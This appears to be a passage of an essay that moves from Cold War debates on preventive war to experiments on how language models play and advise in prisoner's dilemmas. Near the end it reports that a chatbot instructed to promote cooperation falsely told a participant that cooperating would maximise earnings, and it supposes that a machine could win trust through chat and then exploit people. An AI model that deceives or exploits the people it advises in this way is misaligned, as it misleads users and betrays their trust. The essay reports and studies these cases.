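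In a private memo in 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether an endless arms race might oblige the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. By the next year he had firmly rejected the idea. He told reporters that a preventive war was impossible if it would leave cities in ruins, and asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory over a starving, ungoverned territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. His government's security policy then formally ruled out preventive war.

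NSC 68 allowed the United States to strike first only if a Soviet attack was on its way or about to begin, and it noted that new weapons were making the first blow more valuable. Striking first in this situation is called *pre-emptive* war, and it creates its own problem if both sides are prepared to do it.

### Each side's fear of the other's fear

The economist Thomas Schelling studied that problem at RAND. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether fear of each other could drive two rational players to attack even if they understood their situation. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

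His example was a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder might shoot because he fears the burglar will, and the burglar might shoot because he knows the householder has this fear.

Suppose each state loses nothing from peace, 40 from a war it starts, and 100 from a war its rival starts. A state should then strike first if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to attack. This is the preventive war inequality again, but the probability now depends on what the rival thinks this state will do. Peace and war are both equilibria, and each holds if both states expect it.

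Fear can compound. Say each side starts with a 10% fear that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of fear on one side adds 0.8 points on the other. The total is 10 + 8 + 6.4 and so on, which comes to 50%. A danger too small to justify an attack has become large enough. If each point of fear added only half a point, the total would be 20% and both sides would wait. (The arithmetic is that of the multiplier in Keynesian economics, in which Schelling had trained.)

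Schelling found that rational players needn't be caught in this way. If each side only has to decide whether to attack, and the original danger is below the threshold, both can safely hold back. The compounding is more serious when both sides rely on warning systems that sometimes give false alarms. If one side decides to act on weaker warnings, it becomes more dangerous to the other, which then has a reason to do the same. Better advice to one side about when to strike could therefore make both less safe. As in a long prisoner's dilemma, each side's doubts about the other's reasoning matter a great deal, but here doubt makes conflict more likely.

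The remedy was to make striking first less valuable, which states could do by putting missiles in underground silos or submarines, where enough would survive an attack to retaliate. If you would lose 100 in a war the rival starts and 90 in a war you start, you need to be 90% sure of an attack before you strike. Schelling's article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (December 1960) discusses accidental and pre-emptive war and the need for a force that could survive an attack.

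This sometimes reversed the usual advice to disarm. Suppose a missile fired at an enemy missile destroys it 80% of the time, and a state needs ten surviving missiles to deter an attack. If each side has 20 missiles and the attacker fires one at each enemy missile, four survive on average. If each side has 200, 40 survive. A treaty that cut both sides from 200 to 20 would therefore make a surprise attack more tempting. Schelling made this point about limits on missile numbers, although it depends on how well protected the missiles are.

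Schelling also favoured cooperation with the enemy. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, he argued that joint safeguards against surprise attack were part of a sound military policy. Each side gains if the other feels safe enough not to strike first. Schelling's strategic reasoning was of the same general kind as von Neumann's, but it led him to recommend reassuring the Soviet Union.

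### Rapoport's criticism

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, thought the strategists' whole approach was wrong. The historian Philip Mirowski has called Michigan's group of conflict scholars the "peacenik's Rand", as Tomas Rangil (2006) recounts. Rapoport knew game theory well and later entered the tit-for-tat program that won Axelrod's tournament.

In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Anatol Rapoport objected that strategists did not examine their most important assumptions. They assigned probabilities to a nuclear war between great powers, although there had never been one from which to estimate them. They treated the enemy's hostility as fixed, although their own preparations might be increasing it. And they took their government's goals as given, so their calculations left out whether those goals could justify killing millions of people.

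He also thought they had missed the lesson of the prisoner's dilemma. Like supporters of team reasoning, he took the dilemma to show the limits of individual strategic reasoning.

A government that refuses to estimate p still has to decide whether to attack. If it doesn't attack, it is assuming that war is unlikely enough, or that attacking is wrong whatever the odds. But the need to decide doesn't make the estimates any better. Von Neumann's certainty and Russell's changing guesses show how much the advice could depend on a number that nobody knew how to measure.

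### Did game theory produce the advice?

Historians disagree about how much game theory influenced nuclear strategy. Poundstone tells the stories of von Neumann, RAND and preventive war together, and treats the nuclear rivalry as a leading example of a prisoner's dilemma. S. M. Amadae goes further in *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), arguing that the logic of the prisoner's dilemma shaped American nuclear strategy, especially the later turn toward plans for fighting a nuclear war.

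In *History and Strategy* (1991), Marc Trachtenberg finds preventive war thinking throughout the government and military of the early Cold War, well beyond the few people who knew any game theory. He gives the theory little weight. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson, Judy Klein and colleagues, is more about a general ideal of rationality as following formal rules, which game theory helped spread among social scientists.

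The dates support Trachtenberg's view on preventive war. Russell was proposing his ultimatum in 1945, and by Blair's account von Neumann was urging an attack soon after the war. Flood and Dresher didn't run their experiment until 1950. Applying the inequality requires only a forecast and a comparison of losses, and generals had done both for centuries without game theory. Playing the game didn't turn people against preventive war either. Williams, who had patiently taught Alchian to cooperate, also supported it.

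Game theory could still have influenced how later strategists thought about deterrence, which is the main subject of Amadae's argument. But even in that work, Schelling drew a good deal on macroeconomics for his model of surprise attack.

### What the absence of war can show

The United States didn't attack, and the large war that von Neumann thought certain never came. This is strong evidence against his certainty, but much weaker evidence against more moderate forecasts. Suppose two advisors seemed equally credible in 1950, and one put the chance of a later war at 90% while the other put it at 20%. Peace was eight times as likely on the second forecast, so the second advisor now looks much more credible. But if the forecasts had been 40% and 20%, peace would have been only a third more likely on the second. With costs of 30 and 100, those two advisors would have disagreed about whether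 to attack, and decades of peace would be only weak evidence about which was right.

We also can't tell from the outcome how much damage a war in 1950 would have done, or whether peace came from good policy, Soviet caution or luck. The United States rearmed, formed alliances and protected its missiles, so p may have been high in 1950 and then fallen. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is a reason to doubt that p was ever negligible.

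The written record is better evidence about why the government refused. Nitze's group and Eisenhower understood the argument. They refused because they expected more harm from attacking than its advocates did, saw another way to reduce the danger, and objected to starting such a war. An advisor that only did the calculation more exactly would have given them no reason to change their minds, though one that persuaded them of von Neumann's forecast might have.

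## What AI advisors recommend now and whether people listen

People can now ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, how to play a prisoner's dilemma. Some recent models defect whatever the other player does. Others keep cooperating when a selfish player would stop, and several make mistakes that a perfectly rational advisor wouldn't.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which models played games for themselves. These experiments show whether models can find a best response and tend to choose it, but they are only weak evidence of what the models would recommend. A model that cooperates in its own games might still tell a user to defect, especially if the user asks how to earn the most points.

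### Ten-round games with a known end

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran the test closest to the ten-round match. Affonso tested 25 models and told them the total number of rounds. The largest models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, averaged over a set of games that included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

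| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (Anthropic) | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** (Anthropic) | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** (Google) | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** (OpenAI) | 90% | 57% | 47% | 2% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** (OpenAI) | 2% | 2% | 1% | under 1% |

The decline before round 10 is largely retaliation against the fixed strategies, many of which defect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection.

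Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 came closest to calibrated advice. They usually cooperated with cooperators until round 9 and almost never cooperated in round 10, the last round. GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, played as equilibrium advice recommends, which scores poorly against many of these opponents. In the main version of the game, each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Against tit-for-tat, the equilibrium strategy of defecting throughout scores 14 points, cooperating throughout scores 30, and cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting scores 32.

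Claude Opus 4.6 gave up points whenever it cooperated in round 10 of a prisoner's dilemma, yet its written reasoning still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, but also allows that such models may not apply backward induction. Both are familiar explanations for human cooperation, and choices alone can't show which is correct for either a model or a person.

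The figures for the largest models are rough, since each model played each combination of game and opponent only once. Cooperation rates also change quickly from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8% to 57%. If models recommend the same choices they make when playing, a software update could reverse their advice.

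According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the older models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and rarely retaliated when the other player defected only occasionally. But GPT-4 defected permanently after the other player defected once.

High cooperation is evidence against backward reasoning only if the model knows which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% in 15-round matches, but the researchers had hidden the number of rounds from the models. They compared these rates with the prediction of backward reasoning in the first version of the paper and withdrew the comparison in the second.

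### What longer reasoning changes

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If players cooperate because their reasoning is limited, these models should defect more than ordinary models from the same company.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four such pairs, with 100 trials for each model in each game. In their single-round prisoner's dilemma, each player had 100 points and could keep them or give them to the other player, who would receive double. The models also played the dictator game with 100 points.

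| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / o1** (OpenAI) | 95% / 16% | 50% / 42% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking** (Google) | 96% / 3% | 47% / 30% |
| **DeepSeek V3 / R1** (DeepSeek) | 3% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without / with extended thinking** (Anthropic) | 100% / 96% | 41% / 32% |

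Cooperation almost collapsed in two of the pairs. But the reasoning models also gave away less in the dictator game, which needs almost no reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore seems to have made the answers more selfish as well as more sophisticated, a complication that also arises with teams.

Another of Li and Shirado's tests had a similar result. They had GPT-4o break its decision in a four-player public-goods game into steps, and cooperation fell from 96% with one step to 33% with 15. In one trial, the steps that GPT-4o generated ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", although the researchers' description of the game had not told it to be selfish.

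When groups of four models played the game for ten rounds, without being told how long it would last, groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points and groups made up entirely of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but the more o1 models a group contained, the less the group earned in total. GPT-4o also cooperated less over time when grouped with o1. In groups with two of each model, cooperation began at about 58% and ended below 50%.

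Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a game with rewards and punishments. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined either a group whose members could reward or punish each other or one whose members couldn't. It then decided how many tokens to contribute to its group's pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The researchers deliberately left goals out of the prompts.

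On average, the ordinary models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B), while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time and, as a result, earned 39.8 tokens per round, compared with GPT-4o's 48.1. But another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, rising from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The researchers ran the high setting only once, so the trend is uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that more reasoning always makes a model less cooperative.

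Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, told models that a prisoner's dilemma would last exactly one, two or four rounds. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 cooperated at most 3% of the time at any length. GPT-4o cooperated 22% of the time in one-round games, 38% in two-round games and 47% in four-round games. People in the original human experiment, which the study replicated, cooperated 10%, 10% and 21% of the time at those lengths.

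Affonso's later comparison found much smaller differences. With extended thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate went from 40% to 39%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's went from 29% to 27%. DeepSeek R1, a thinking model, cooperated slightly more than the ordinary DeepSeek V3 (37% against 31%). In all three pairs, the thinking version scored higher in games that test strategic depth, including the centipede. Better strategic reasoning therefore doesn't always lead models to defect.

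### Mistakes an exact advisor wouldn't make

A perfectly rational advisor would recommend the same move for the same game, however it was described. Zheng and colleagues told some models that a game would last one round, and others that it had a 0% chance of continuing after the first round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time with the first description and 100% of the time with the second. Mentioning continuation, even with a 0% chance, may have been enough to elicit the usual reasons for cooperating in a long relationship.

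A mistake in arithmetic can also lead a model to cooperate. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model's explanation of its play in a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini wrote that it should expect four rounds and chose tit-for-tat to maximise its score. The correct figure is one and a third. The payoffs were 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating throughout therefore earned an average of 4 points and defecting throughout earned 5.3. If the match had averaged four rounds, cooperating would have earned 12 and defecting 8. Gemini's cooperation in this match was a case of bounded rationality that correct arithmetic could have ended.

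Calibrated advice also depends on noticing how the other player behaves. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a simple program. Four times out of five, the program repeated its move after losing, and after winning it switched to the move it had just beaten. A player can exploit this by repeating a winning move and, after a loss, copying the program's last move. People finished an average of 25 points ahead of the program, but the models finished 16 points behind, and DeepSeek R1 finished 53 behind. The models did better than people against a second program with different habits. The reasoning models had no clear advantage over the ordinary ones, though each model played each program only three times.

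The standard theory may also fail to predict a model's choice against something like itself. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. The models cooperated more when the score was high, although each decision was sampled only ten times. One possible rationale is that similar players will probably make the same choice. With the standard payoffs, if the two choices match with probability s, cooperating is associated with an average of 5s + (1 − s) points and defecting with 3s + 7(1 − s). Cooperating has the higher average when s is above 75%.

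This calculation is invalid in standard game theory, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's. But if Rose and Colin both followed advice from a model that used it, and both knew this, they would each get 5 points in a single round instead of 3. So if everyone took advice from one popular model, the effect could be very different from everyone following best-response advice.

### Do people take the advice?

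*AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024) tested what people do after a chatbot recommends a move. In the experiment, 500 people played a single prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, except that mutual defection paid 2 instead of 3. Some played without advice. The others first had four minutes to chat with GPT-4o, which had instructions to promote either cooperation or defection. They all knew that the other player could use the same chatbot. Some also knew which choice it promoted, and that the other player knew this too.

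Without a chatbot, 79% of people cooperated. The rates for the others, which follow from the researchers' regression figures, were as follows.

| | Players didn't know what the chatbot promoted | Both players knew |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot promoted defection** | 54% | 26% |
| **Chatbot promoted cooperation** | 79% | 90% |

People who knew about the chatbot's instructions cooperated least when it promoted defection and most when it promoted cooperation, although the researchers had expected them to ignore it. A likely reason is that they learned something about the other player from the instructions. Aharon and colleagues found that people's expectations of the other player also moved in the direction the chatbot promoted, and most people said they would match what they expected the other player to do.

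The chatbot's advice to defect and its argument for defecting were correct for a selfish player, but the advice left players worse off as a group. If players who cooperate at these rates are paired at random, they average 4.5 points each without a chatbot, 3.9 when the chatbot quietly promotes defection, and 3.0 when both players know that it does.

But the soundness of the argument doesn't fully explain why people followed the advice. While promoting cooperation, the chatbot falsely told one participant that cooperating would maximise their earnings. People who knew it had been instructed to promote cooperation still cooperated more than those without a chatbot. Exact advice may therefore have to compete with bad advice that is stated confidently.

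About a quarter of the people who could use the chatbot never asked it about the game. Among those who asked, were told to defect and didn't know about the chatbot's instructions, only 36% cooperated, although people who ask for advice may differ from people who don't. The experiment also had only one round, so the argument for defecting was short. In a ten-round game, people might be less willing to accept a recommendation to defect from the first round, because the argument is longer and following it often earns them fewer points.

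### Playing against a machine

Machine advice changes cooperation partly through how other people treat the player who uses it, and earlier experiments suggest they might treat that player worse. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes work by Karpus and colleagues on games played only once and without communication. People expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a person would, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

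In Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either GPT-5.2 or another person. After each round, the match had an 80% chance of continuing. Each player earned 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing.

Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds, but they would have earned more by cooperating more often. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of matches and mostly played like tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns an average of 150 points per match, while always defecting earns 105. An exact advisor that knew how GPT-5.2 played would therefore have raised cooperation.

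A single exchange of messages before each match had much the same effect, raising cooperation to 84%. Chatting before every round raised it only slightly further, to 85%. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated slightly more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although the difference had faded by the last three matches. They also seemed to trust GPT-5.2 more, as the researchers estimate that 40% of players cooperated with it unconditionally, compared with 15% when the partner was human. Partners defected so rarely that it is hard to tell unconditional cooperation from tit-for-tat. But if the estimate is roughly right, a machine that won people's trust through chat and then followed best-response advice could exploit many of them.

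People may care less about whether a player is a machine when they are in larger groups. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had groups of three people and one simple program play ten rounds of a public-goods game. They told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human. The label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100, if at all. The program's strategy also made little difference, whether it contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average.

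How much people gave depended mainly on how much they and their group had given in the previous round. They saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell which member had held back. Someone following a selfish advisor in such a group would be just as hard to identify.
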